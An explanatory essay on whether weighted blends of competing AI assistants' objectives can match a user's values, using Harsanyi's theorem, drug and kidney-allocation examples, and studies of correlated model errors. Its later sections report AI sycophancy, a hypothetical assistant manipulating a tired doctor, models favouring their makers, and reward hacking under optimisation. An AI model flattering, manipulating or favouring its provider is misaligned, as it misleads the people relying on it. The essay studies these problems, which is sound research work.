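Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme that bounds the same answer from the other side. Here the dual finds two lotteries, x and y, that make Alice's violation as large as possible. For the four drugs, the first programme gives the weights 5/12 and 4/12, and the dual gives the trial and drug 3 as the lotteries. The weights achieve an error of 0.025, and the lotteries prove that no weights can achieve a smaller one.

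The best blend overrates drugs 1, 2 and 4, which make up the trial, and underrates drug 3. Alice can therefore tell from the dual's lotteries which drugs the blend rates too high and which too low.

Collina and colleagues require the weights to total at most one, which can make their alignment error larger than v/2. For example, with the original three drugs, weights of 0.375 on AI 1 and 0.25 on AI 2 give an exact match. Halving all of both systems' scores leaves their preferences unchanged, but an exact match then needs weights of 0.75 and 0.5, which total 1.25. With the total limited to one, the smallest possible error rises from zero to 0.025. Where their theorems hold for any total, v/2 is the better measure because it doesn't depend on the scale a provider uses.

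### Why the plain average is the wrong test

When all three companies take part, the plain average of their assistants' objectives matches Alice's values. If the third company withdraws, the average of the other two overrates drugs 1 and 2. A sceptic might then conclude that two companies' assistants can't represent her values.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because other weights still give an exact match. We can work them out from the differences between the drugs' scores. Alice scores drug 1 higher than drug 3 by 0.3, and drug 2 higher than drug 3 by 0.2. For AI 1 these differences are 0.6 and 0.2, and for AI 2 they are 0.3 and 0.5. An exact match therefore has to satisfy two equations:

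0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂ = 0.3

0.2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.2

The solution is w₁ = 0.375 and w₂ = 0.25, with a constant of 0.1125 added to bring the scores to the right level. The weights sum to 0.625, which is less than 1, so the blend shrinks the differences that the sponsors' biases have exaggerated. The weights differ because the two biases distort different comparisons.

A plain average can also work when developers all aim at Alice's values and miss independently, and Collina and colleagues calculate how many systems are enough. Let N be the number of possible outcomes. The average is within ε of Alice's utility on every outcome, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of systems k satisfies

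k > ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

For a thousand outcomes, an error of 0.05 and a 95% chance of success, this comes to about 2,100 systems. For a million outcomes, it is about 3,500. The number grows slowly as outcomes are added, but it is far larger than the number of AI companies. Well-chosen weights can do better with fewer systems. When Collina and colleagues compared AI scores with people's film ratings, the plain average did worse than the best single system, while weighted combinations did better.

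So a bad average is weak evidence against a blend, and so is an exact match on three drugs as evidence for one. Suppose another doctor ranks drug 1 first and drug 3 last, like Alice, but has a different opinion of drug 2. As long as she places it at least a third of the way up from drug 3 to drug 1, some blend of AI 1 and AI 2 matches her exactly. Many other doctors would meet this condition too, so the match is almost no evidence that these assistants suit her.

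This is because three outcomes and two systems give two differences to match and two weights to match them with. In general, n outcomes give n − 1 differences. If there are that many linearly independent systems, only the ban on negative weights can prevent an exact match. Each additional outcome adds an equation but no new weight, so a close fit is more impressive when there are more outcomes.

A blend that easily fits three drugs can still fail on a fourth. If the fourth drug has no sponsor and a benefit of b, both assistants score it at b, but the blend scores it at 0.625b + 0.1125, which is correct only if b is 0.3. A drug with a benefit of 0.65 would be better than any of the others, but the blend would score it at about 0.52 and rank drug 1 above it.

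### Average error and worst-case error

With real data, researchers usually choose weights that make the average error small. A common measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error across outcomes. Nascimento's formula and the theorems of Collina and colleagues concern the worst-case error, which can be much larger.

In the four-drug example, the weights with the lowest RMSE are about 0.41 and 0.31. They give an RMSE of 0.020 but underrate drug 3 by 0.033, more than the linear programme's largest error of 0.025. For the same outcomes, ε can be larger than the lowest RMSE but not smaller, because the RMSE can't exceed the largest error.

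The gap between the worst error and the RMSE can widen as the table grows. If a blend is exact on 999 outcomes and off by 0.5 on one more, its RMSE is only 0.016. For a complete table of n outcomes, the worst error is at most √n times the RMSE. This limit is useful for four outcomes, where it is twice the RMSE, but for a thousand outcomes and an RMSE of 0.05 it is about 1.6, which is larger than any possible error on a scale from 0 to 1.

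In their follow-up paper, Collina and colleagues measured RMSE because, they say, calculating the worst-case error over every combination of actions and states would have been impractical. They describe a small RMSE as necessary but not sufficient for their theorems to apply with a small error. They argue that RMSE can be a good proxy when the numbers of actions and states are modest. That is reasonable if the data cover nearly all of the actions and states.

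Another problem is that a sample leaves out some outcomes. Minimising the largest error in the sample, instead of the average, only partly helps. Engineers use a similar method, called the scenario approach, to design systems that meet their requirements under randomly sampled conditions. According to *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025), the main results of this approach limit the probability that a new sample will violate the requirements. For Alice, such a result would limit how often the blend's error exceeds a given level on new outcomes drawn in the same way, but not how large the error is when it does.

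More data may not help either. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019) points out that if the sampling distribution has "holes" where the maximum lies, the samples never reach it. For example, if Alice's table contains only sponsored drugs, adding more of them will never reveal how the blend treats unsponsored drugs.

Rare errors matter more here than they would if outcomes arose at random, because providers choose how their models behave to influence what Alice does. A reward model used in training may agree well with human judgments at first, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes the model being trained towards answers that were rare in the reward model's own training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reward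 looks predictive in training, yet optimising for it makes people less likely to accept the model's answers. Neither paper is about blends, but a blend fitted to a sample could fail in the same way if anyone optimises for it.

For one of their theorems, Collina and colleagues note that the blend has to match Alice's values closely only on outcomes that could arise when the providers compete and on those that a perfectly aligned system would bring about. This is a weaker requirement than a close fit on every conceivable outcome, but it doesn't make a random sample any safer to rely on, because the outcomes that matter depend on the providers' strategies. A survey of ordinary questions may include few of them.

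Showing that a blend is poor is much easier than showing that it is good, because a single comparison can give a lower limit on ε, while an upper limit has to cover every relevant outcome. If every system ranks x at least as high as y, and Alice prefers y by 0.2, then ε is at least 0.1 for any blend, however small its average error on the data. An auditor with limited time might therefore learn more by looking for comparisons like this than by adding typical cases to the sample.

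## Values that the AI systems ignore, share wrongly or treat separately

If Alice disagrees with a ranking that all the AI systems share, she isn't necessarily confused. Even if she satisfies all four axioms, the systems may ignore something she values or all share the same bias. They may pursue separately things she wants together. She may care about how she reaches a decision as well as what she decides.

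### A value that no system registers

Suppose drug 1 comes either as a tablet to take at home or as an infusion that keeps the patient in hospital, and both work equally well. The assistants score only the medical benefit and the sponsor's interest, so they all give both forms the same score. Alice cares about her patients' lives outside the hospital and scores the tablet 0.2 higher.

Every blend gives the two forms the same score. At best, that score is halfway between Alice's numbers, 0.1 too low for the tablet and 0.1 too high for the infusion. In general, if every system is indifferent between two outcomes and Alice's utilities for them differ by d, no blend can come closer than d/2 to her utility.

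An assistant that registers the difference helps much only if it gives the difference enough importance. Ignoring the sponsors, suppose Alice's score for a treatment is its medical benefit, from 0 to 0.8, plus 0.2 if the patient can stay at home. A new assistant scores the benefit plus 0.05 for staying at home, and the others score the benefit alone. A weight of four on the new assistant would give staying at home its full 0.2, but it would also quadruple the benefit, and no assistant scores benefit negatively to offset the increase. If every level of benefit is available both at home and in hospital, the nearest blend gives the new assistant a weight of one. Adding this assistant therefore reduces the error only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.075.

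### A bias that every system shares

Suppose Alice shows the assistants a treatment plan with a flaw in it. She prefers hearing about the flaw and revising the plan to keeping the plan and feeling reassured, by a margin of 0.2. If every assistant's behaviour promotes reassurance, the unanimity violation is at least 0.2. The alignment error is half the largest violation, so it is at least 0.1.

AI researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. Of the human answers that took a clear position, 39% endorsed what the user had done. The Decoder reports that the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, so even the least flattering model endorsed users' actions about twice as often as people did. The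 researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts by people whom a Reddit community had found to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The average can be high without the models being unanimous. If the typical model sides with the poster half the time, then on many posts at least one of the 11 probably does not, and a blend could give that model more weight. A lean would rule out a blend only if every system had it in the same comparison.

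*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) comes closer to testing for that. Parikh gave 106 models from more than 20 companies 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and asked about both options in each choice so that a model's own taste would cancel out. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. But when the user instead ended with "right?", 35 models agreed significantly less than with a neutral question and only 8 agreed significantly more. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less.

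The models lean in different directions on one phrasing, but almost all lean the same way on another. A user who wants an answer that doesn't depend on how committed she sounds could find systems that balance each other on the first phrasing, but could hardly do so on the second. A cat's name matters little, and Parikh chose two defensible options, but the same lean would matter more if Alice had settled on the wrong diagnosis.

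### Goods that are valuable only together

Even unbiased systems can fail Alice if each pursues a single good and she wants a balance. Suppose she is treating a dying patient who wants to be comfortable but awake enough to talk to his family. AI 1 aims only to relieve his pain, and AI 2 aims only to keep him alert.

| | AI 1 | AI 2 | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sedation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No sedation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
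| Light sedation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Tossing a coin between heavy sedation and none gives each assistant an expected utility of 0.5, so both rank the coin toss above light sedation. Alice scores the coin toss at 0 and light sedation at 1, so the violation is as large as her whole scale. The nearest blend is the constant 0.5, which gives both assistants zero weight and has an error of 0.5.

Suppose a better drug raises both assistants' scores for light sedation to 0.6. The blend 5U₁ + 5U₂ − 5 now gives 0, 0 and 1, which matches Alice's values exactly.

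The threshold is 0.5 because each assistant gives the coin toss a score of 0.5. Let m be the score that both give to light sedation. If m is below 0.5, both assistants prefer the toss, while Alice prefers light sedation. If m is exactly 0.5, both are indifferent, so neither assistant's objective reflects Alice's preference for light sedation over the toss. If m is above 0.5, all three prefer light sedation. Setting the blend's scores equal to Alice's gives each assistant a weight of 1/(2m − 1), which is positive only when m is above 0.5.

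The error therefore jumps from 0.5 to zero as m passes 0.5, but the weights needed just above 0.5 are very large. At m = 0.51 each weight is 50, so a mistake of 0.01 in measuring one assistant's score for an outcome would move the blend's score by half of Alice's scale. If the weights can total at most one, the error doesn't jump, and it is still 0.45 at m = 0.6.

Even the exact match at 0.6 depends on there being only three outcomes. A fourth outcome, a botched dose that leaves the patient both drowsy and in pain, breaks it. Alice and both assistants score this outcome at 0, but the blend that fitted perfectly gives it −5. No other weights do well either, because both assistants are indifferent between the coin toss and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of light sedation and a 1/6 chance of the botched dose. Every blend therefore gives the toss and the gamble the same score, while Alice scores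 the toss at 0 and the gamble at 5/6. The largest error must be at least half that difference, which is 5/12 or about 0.42, and the best blend has exactly this error.

A weighted sum treats pain relief and alertness as substitutes, so each extra unit of alertness adds the same amount to the blend's score, however much pain the patient is in. But for Alice, alertness has no value to a patient in agony. Adding more assistants that each pursue only pain relief or only alertness would not solve this problem, but adding a palliative care assistant whose objective rewards pain relief and alertness together would.

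### How Alice reaches her decision

Alice might prescribe drug 1 after weighing the evidence for herself. She might also prescribe it because an AI assistant noticed that she was tired and used a story about a lawsuit to frighten her. The patient gets the same drug for the same illness in both cases, but many people would say that something went wrong in the second, even if drug 1 was the right choice.

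Collina and colleagues can't represent this difference, because they define every utility function over Alice's action and the state of the world. In their model, chance fixes the state before the conversation starts and Alice chooses her action after it ends, so neither records what happened in between. If she values the two routes to the prescription at 0.6 and 0.4, the model must give both the same value. The best choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.1 for each route.

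The description of an outcome could include the conversation itself. Harsanyi's theorem would still apply, and a blend could match Alice if some system's objective gave enough importance to her independence of mind. This would make the problem visible but not solve it. If no system's objective did so, Alice would have a value that none of them registers, and if every provider gained from persuading her, the systems would share a bias.

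It would also need a different model of the user. Collina and colleagues assume in their basic model that Alice draws the correct conclusions from whatever the assistants tell her, so an assistant can withhold information from her but cannot exploit mistakes in her reasoning.

Real users are easier to influence. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that was set either to flatter them or not to. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The version of the work published in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in all (Cheng et al., 2026).

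These results make it harder to say what a blend should match. If someone measured Alice's values by asking how satisfied she was afterwards, the flattery would make her answers more favourable, and a blend of flattering systems might fit them well. The same blend would fit much less well if she valued making up her own mind and had said so beforehand.

### Whether more systems would help

Collina and colleagues' bound for the plain average makes precise part of the hope that a large enough market will contain every value and cancel every bias. The bound assumes that each system's score for each outcome lies between 0 and 1, equals Alice's score on average, and is independent of the other systems' scores.

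Hoeffding's inequality is a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities. It implies that, for a single outcome, the chance that the average of k systems' scores misses Alice's score by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2kε²). The chance of such a miss on at least one outcome is at most the sum of the chances for each outcome, and requiring that sum to be less than δ gives the bound.

With 10 actions, 100 states and ε = δ = 0.05, Alice needs about 2,120 independent systems. Halving the permitted error ε to 0.025 raises the number to nearly 8,500, because ε is squared in the exponent.

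The bound is conservative because it allows each system's scores to be anywhere on the scale. If every score fell within a band 0.2 wide, the same inequality would require 85 systems. That is still a lot, but not absurd if different versions and fine-tuned variants of a model count as separate systems.

Independence is the harder condition. Suppose each system's error on some outcome has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the errors of any two systems have the same correlation. The standard deviation of the average error is then:

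| Number of systems | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.142 |
| 2,120 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.141 |

Thousands of systems are equivalent to no more than two independent ones when the correlation is 0.5, and to ten when it is 0.1.

A bias that all developers share is even worse. Suppose every system overrates reassuring answers by 0.2, on top of its random error. Adding systems shrinks the random error, but the average stays 0.2 too high on those answers. The best constant correction lowers every score by 0.1, which leaves reassuring answers 0.1 too high and all others 0.1 too low, however many systems there are.

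Unequal weights can't cancel the bias while every system has it in the same direction, but adding one system with the opposite bias might be enough. If that system underrates reassuring answers by 0.3 and is otherwise accurate, a weight of 0.4 on it and 0.6 on any of the others removes the bias. Alice would gain more from adding this system than from adding a thousand that share the original bias.

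### How similar today's models are

The evidence on shared errors is clearest for questions with right answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Alice may therefore get less diversity from better models.

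Their third test used ratings, which are closer to a utility function. Twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés suited various jobs, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, averaging the models' ratings reduces the typical error by less than a fifth, however many models are used.

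Part of this correlation may come from the human raters, since an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. But if Alice's own judgments are unusual and every model gives the usual ones, the models still share an error relative to her.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how shared errors affect a majority vote. It reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

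In the same data, all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of questions. This is better news for blends, because the unanimity condition fails only when no system agrees with Alice, whereas an average suffers whenever most systems err. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on a harder test, where all four models were wrong on 6 of 46 questions, but the sample is small. Both counts understate the difficulty, because a blend must also match Alice's preferences between gambles. Two systems that err on different questions can still agree with each other and disagree with Alice about a gamble that combines those questions, as the rival sponsors did over the trial of drugs 1, 2 and 4.

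*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) put a Swiss policy questionnaire to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the national parliament. All the models fell in one narrow region, left of the parliament's centre. Average agreement among 19 leading models, each from a different family, was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% among politicians of the same party. A model's country of origin made no detectable difference.

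But the models were less similar on concrete questions. Barmettler also asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok voted yes on 6% of them and Mistral's model on 17%, while the other models' rates did not differ significantly from 50%. Depending on the model, its votes matched the public's decision 60% to 98% of the time. Alice chooses between particular treatments, not general principles, so the referendums are probably the better guide to how much variety she can find.

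The most disputed claims come from studies of open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests that had no single right answer. They measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. By this measure, answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average.

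Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same request will look alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request did not explain all of the similarity. Without human answers for comparison, though, nobody could say whether the remaining similarity was unusual.

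*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared how similar answers were between models and between people, using 23 openly available models and 13 languages. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, against 0.657 for answers from two people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight all involved very small models whose text outside English tended to break down. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. The paper ruled out length as the explanation for the similarity among a single model's answers, but did not report the same check for answers from different models.

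Similar prose is weak evidence of similar objectives, since two assistants can write almost the same paragraph and recommend different drugs. Of all these findings, the correlated résumé ratings are the strongest reason to doubt that averaging will help, because a blend adds up ratings.

Alice might try to create the missing variety herself by asking one model to imitate many different people. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, tested this with policy choices made by 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil. They described each person to a model and asked it to choose as that person would. In the main comparisons, the imitated people's mapped answers varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the real people's. Labelling the ends of the left–right scale made the political divisions more realistic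 but did not restore the missing variety.

Larger weights would not necessarily make up for this. If the personas share most of their opinions and differ only slightly, raising the weights magnifies the shared opinions along with the differences, just as a larger weight on staying at home also magnified the medical benefit.

### When commercial interests differ

Defenders of the market can fairly reply that many of these shared mistakes are a poor guide to whether the companies' aims conflict. In the model of Collina and colleagues, the utility functions can belong to the companies that deploy the systems, and no company wants its model to misread Colombian law. Two drug makers may train their assistants on the same data and still want Alice to prescribe different drugs. Similar training errors make the systems' misses less likely to average out, but the example of the rival sponsors still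 holds.

Some evidence suggests that models reflect their makers. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, and then to rate how favourable each description was. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. That comparison mixes the effects of maker and language, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences between American companies' models.

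*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measures whether models treat their own makers more favourably in news stories about controversies. On its scale, 0 means no partiality and 1 means entirely favourable to the model's own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15. These biases can offset one another, because each company's model favours a different company.

But rivals also share interests. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to return to it, so every company that wants returning customers has a reason to flatter them. Competition for those customers could strengthen the bias.

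The drug example has the same weakness, because the sponsors compete over which drug Alice prescribes but all gain when she prescribes one. Each of the three assistants adds 0.3 to the score of its own sponsor's drug. Suppose physiotherapy, which none of the sponsors sells, has a benefit of 0.55. Alice scores a drug picked at random from the three, with equal chances, at 0.47, so she prefers physiotherapy. Each assistant adds 0.1 to that score, because its own sponsor's drug has a one-in-three chance of being picked. All three therefore score the random drug at 0.57 and rank it above physiotherapy.

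The nearest blend now has an error of about 0.047, whereas an exact match was possible with the original three drugs. A fourth assistant that added 0.3 to physiotherapy would restore the match, with a weight of 1/4 on each assistant, but someone would need a reason to build it.

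## Fair chances and attitudes to risk

In every example so far, Alice has had a utility function, even when no blend could match it. But people with certain ordinary preferences don't have one. Peter Diamond described one such preference, for giving people a fair chance, in a 1967 reply to Harsanyi.

### One kidney and two patients

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, present Diamond's case as a choice about a transplant. Two patients need the only available kidney equally badly, would benefit from it equally and have waited equally long. Suppose Alice has to decide who gets it, and she has two preferences:

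- She is indifferent between giving the kidney to patient 1 and giving it to patient 2.
- She would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either of them outright.

Each preference seems reasonable, but together they violate independence. Since Alice is indifferent between the two gifts, independence requires her to stay indifferent when we mix each of them, half and half, with the same third lottery. Let the third lottery be giving the kidney to patient 1. Mixing that gift with itself changes nothing, and mixing it with the gift to patient 2 produces the coin toss. So independence requires Alice to be indifferent between the toss and giving the kidney to patient 1, but she isn't.

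The conflict arises even without an exact tie. If Alice slightly favoured patient 1, independence would require her to rank the toss between the two gifts, so she still couldn't prefer it to both. According to *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, even very weak requirements of fair chances are inconsistent with the axiom.

Now suppose that AI 1 comes from patient 1's insurer and scores 1 if he gets the kidney and 0 if he doesn't. AI 2 does the same for patient 2. Both score the toss at 0.5, so a blend gives these scores:

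- Kidney to patient 1: w₁ + c
- Kidney to patient 2: w₂ + c
- Coin toss: (w₁ + w₂)/2 + c

The weights must be equal to match Alice's indifference between the patients, and the toss then scores the same as either gift. If the weights are unequal, the toss scores between the two gifts. No weights, even negative ones, make the toss score higher than both gifts.

Alice still satisfies the unanimity condition. AI 1's objective is to make patient 1's chance as high as possible and AI 2's is to make it as low as possible, so they disagree about any two lotteries that give him different chances, and Alice never opposes a ranking they share. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't imply that her values are a blend of their objectives, because it assumes that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, and she doesn't.

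People find choices like this hard. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes disagreement and hesitation as widespread in experiments on kidney allocation, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that individual answers are also unstable. But hesitation is only weak evidence of Diamond's preference, since someone may hesitate because she can't compare the patients.

Some reasons for tossing a coin are consistent with independence. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes the trial of a seaman called Holmes, who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because doing so puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly because it guards against "partiality and oppression". Someone who tosses a coin only to guard against prejudice, or to make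 the losers more willing to accept the result, values the toss for its effects. A full description of the outcomes would include those effects, and her preferences could then satisfy all the axioms. Diamond's objection applies only if she values the fair chance in itself.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi denied that it does. If he was right and Alice came to agree, she would be indifferent between the toss and the gifts, and any blend with equal weights would rank all three as she does. But a blend has to match the values Alice actually has, and she may still care about fair chances even if she ought not to.

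He also argued that even if chance did make allocations fairer, a coin flip would be unnecessary, because luck had already helped determine who fell ill and when. Epstein and Segal quote him asking why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

Epstein and Segal agree that natural luck can replace a coin toss. Suppose an army must draft one of two people who are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue. A rule that drafts the green-eyed person is fair when judged from before they were born, since either might have had green eyes. But a society that follows this rule is no longer indifferent about whom to draft, so it has no reason to toss a coin as well. Similarly, if Alice's hospital gives each kidney to whoever registered first, and the order of registration was a matter of luck, she isn't indifferent between the patients.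 Diamond's objection applies when no earlier lottery has determined the choice.

Another criticism is that any reason to toss a coin once is a reason to keep tossing it forever. If patient 1 wins, Alice still has one kidney and two equally needy patients. Epstein and Segal answer that the patients' claims are no longer equal, because patient 2 has had his chance. Suppose Alice values a policy by multiplying the two patients' overall chances of getting the kidney. One toss gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and giving the kidney to one patient outright gives 1 × 0 = 0. If she tosses again whenever patient 1 wins but stops whenever patient 2 wins, patient 1's overall chance drops to 1/4 and the product to 3/16. If she tosses again whoever wins, the product returns to 1/4, so she never gains by tossing again.

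This answer is convincing, but it makes Alice's later choices depend on something that didn't happen. Epstein and Segal give an example with one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. Each person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. Society ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities, so the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money.

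Suppose person 1 wins. If society then multiplied the utilities again, it would break its promise and give all the money to person 2, because that gives 10 × 3 = 30, while sharing the money gives 12 × 2 = 24. To keep its promise, society has to average each person's utility with what that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. Sharing the money then gives 7 × 7 = 49, and giving it all to person 2 gives 6 × 7.5 = 45. What might have happened doesn't affect the choices of AI systems that maximise expected utility, so it doesn't affect a blend of their objectives either.

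### Making fairness part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome replied to Diamond that the outcomes should be described more fully. Getting a kidney by winning a fair toss differs from getting it because the doctor picked you, much as Bradley and Stefánsson say that getting something honestly differs from getting it dishonestly. Under this description, the coin toss no longer leads to the same outcomes as the gifts, so preferring it doesn't violate any axiom.

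Collina and colleagues' model can already represent this, because an outcome includes Alice's action. If tossing a coin is one of her actions, "toss, and patient 1 wins" and "give the kidney to patient 1" are separate outcomes. Suppose she scores a fair allocation 1, an unfair one 0.9 and a wasted kidney 0, while both AI systems' objectives give no weight to fairness.

| | Alice | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
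| Patient 1 gets it by a toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient 2 gets it by a toss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient 1 gets it outright | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient 2 gets it outright | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody gets it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice now has a utility function, but she fails the unanimity condition. Both systems are indifferent between patient 1 winning the kidney by a toss and getting it outright, but she prefers the toss by 0.1. The alignment error is therefore half of 0.1, or 0.05, and the blend 0.95U₁ + 0.95U₂ achieves it.

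Redescription has turned an inconsistency into a value that is missing from every AI system's objective. This is an improvement because Alice can measure the error, and it is small compared with the difference between using the kidney and wasting it. She also knows that the error would disappear if AI 3's objective assigned 1 to a fair allocation and 0 to anything else, since 0.9U₁ + 0.9U₂ + 0.1U₃ would then match her values exactly.

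The score of 0.9 determines how much risk Alice would accept for the sake of fairness. If tossing a coin caused a delay with a 10% chance of ruining the kidney, the toss would score 0.9, the same as an outright gift, so she would accept any smaller risk. Broome also weighs the fairness of a lottery against other considerations. He holds that when a good can't go to everyone with a claim to it, a lottery gives each claim some "surrogate satisfaction", which can outweigh fairness in the final distribution. Lazenby (2014) disagrees, arguing that the lottery's contribution should count only when fairness in outcome is equal. That would still favour the toss for Alice's two patients, but no fixed number of points could represent the toss's contribution in general, because even the smallest loss of fairness in outcome would outweigh it.

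A harder problem for redescription is that an outcome's fairness may depend on what else could have happened. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, notes that Broome himself saw this. Whether patient 1 got the kidney fairly depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. But the axioms require Alice to rank every lottery over the outcomes in the table, including one in which patient 1 is certain to get the kidney by a fair toss. No such lottery could exist, because a toss he was certain to win wouldn't be fair.

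The error of 0.05 doesn't depend on these impossible lotteries, because it arises from the three things Alice can actually do: give the kidney to patient 1, give it to patient 2, or toss the coin. Neither AI system's objective depends on how a patient got the kidney, so any blend scores the toss at the average of its scores for the two gifts. Alice scores the toss 0.1 above the average of her scores for the gifts. Any blend must therefore differ from Alice's score by at least 0.05 on at least one of the three options.

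### Scoring the procedure

Karni thinks that Diamond's example exposes a confusion between two uses of chance. A coin toss can be a risk that people face or a way of treating them fairly, and he sees no reason why the axioms for risk should also govern fairness. He therefore has people rank procedures themselves, such as tossing a coin or giving the kidney to patient 1. People still obey all the axioms for lotteries over procedures, but a procedure's value need not be the average value of the allocations it might produce.

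In his example, each person's utility is the square root of their chance of getting the good. An even toss is then worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each. If society adds the two utilities with equal weights, the total is highest when the chances are equal. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, and society strictly prefers the toss.

This works only if "toss a coin" differs from "let chance decide which patient to favour", although the probabilities are the same. Karni uses a story from Mark Machina to show how they might differ. A mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. She may well prefer to toss a coin in front of them rather than toss it in another room and announce only the result.

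If AI 1 and AI 2 scored procedures in Karni's way, Alice could match her preference exactly by giving each a weight of one half. The blend would score each gift at 0.5 and the toss at 0.71. This requires both systems to score the toss at 0.71 themselves. If each counted only its own patient's average success, it would score the toss at 0.5, and the blend would again score the toss and the gifts equally.

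Karni expects people to meet this requirement because he thinks their personal preferences already include a sense of justice. To check this, he suggests a case in which three patients, A, B and C, have equal claims to one kidney, and A compares two lotteries. The first gives A, B and C chances of 40%, 60% and 0%, and the second gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. A's own chance is the same in both, but A may prefer the second because it treats B and C more fairly. An auditor could put the same comparison to A's assistant. If the assistant ranks the lotteries equally, its objective probably doesn't include fairness between the other patients, and for a blend to include this concern, it would have to come from another system's objective.

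### Rules that are not weighted sums

Alice could instead accept that she violates independence and look for a more complicated formula. Epstein and Segal replace independence with two weaker conditions on social preferences, both of which apply when society is indifferent between two lotteries. The first condition is that a one-third chance of one lottery and a two-thirds chance of the other is exactly as good as the reverse. The second is that if some people prefer one lottery and others prefer the other, an even chance of each is better than either.

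They prove that, together with continuity and a strong unanimity condition, these conditions require a quadratic formula, which includes squares and products of the individuals' expected utilities. For two AI systems, one family of these formulas is

λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1, and all utilities are positive or zero. With λ = 0.5, each gift scores 0.5 and the toss scores 0.75. As λ approaches 1, the formula approaches (U₁ + U₂)², which ranks lotteries in the same order as the plain sum. A smaller λ puts a larger penalty on unequal chances.

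The extra flexibility makes a good fit to a small sample weaker evidence that the formula is right. With ten systems, a blend has ten weights to find, but a general quadratic formula has 65 coefficients. The formula also depends on where each system's scale starts. When λ is 0, Alice ranks options by the product U₁U₂, which puts the toss first. If we add 1 to all of AI 1's scores, its preferences don't change, but the product is now 1 for giving the kidney to patient 2 and 0.75 for the toss, so the toss no longer comes first. Alice could correct for the shift with different coefficients, but only if she knew about it. In a blend, the shift adds the same amount to every option's score, so the ranking doesn't change.

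Karni objects that a quadratic rule can rank a gamble between a better procedure and a worse one above getting the better procedure for certain. This ranking makes sense when the gamble itself makes the allocation fair. But if the descriptions of the procedures already include their fairness, a further gamble between them should add nothing.

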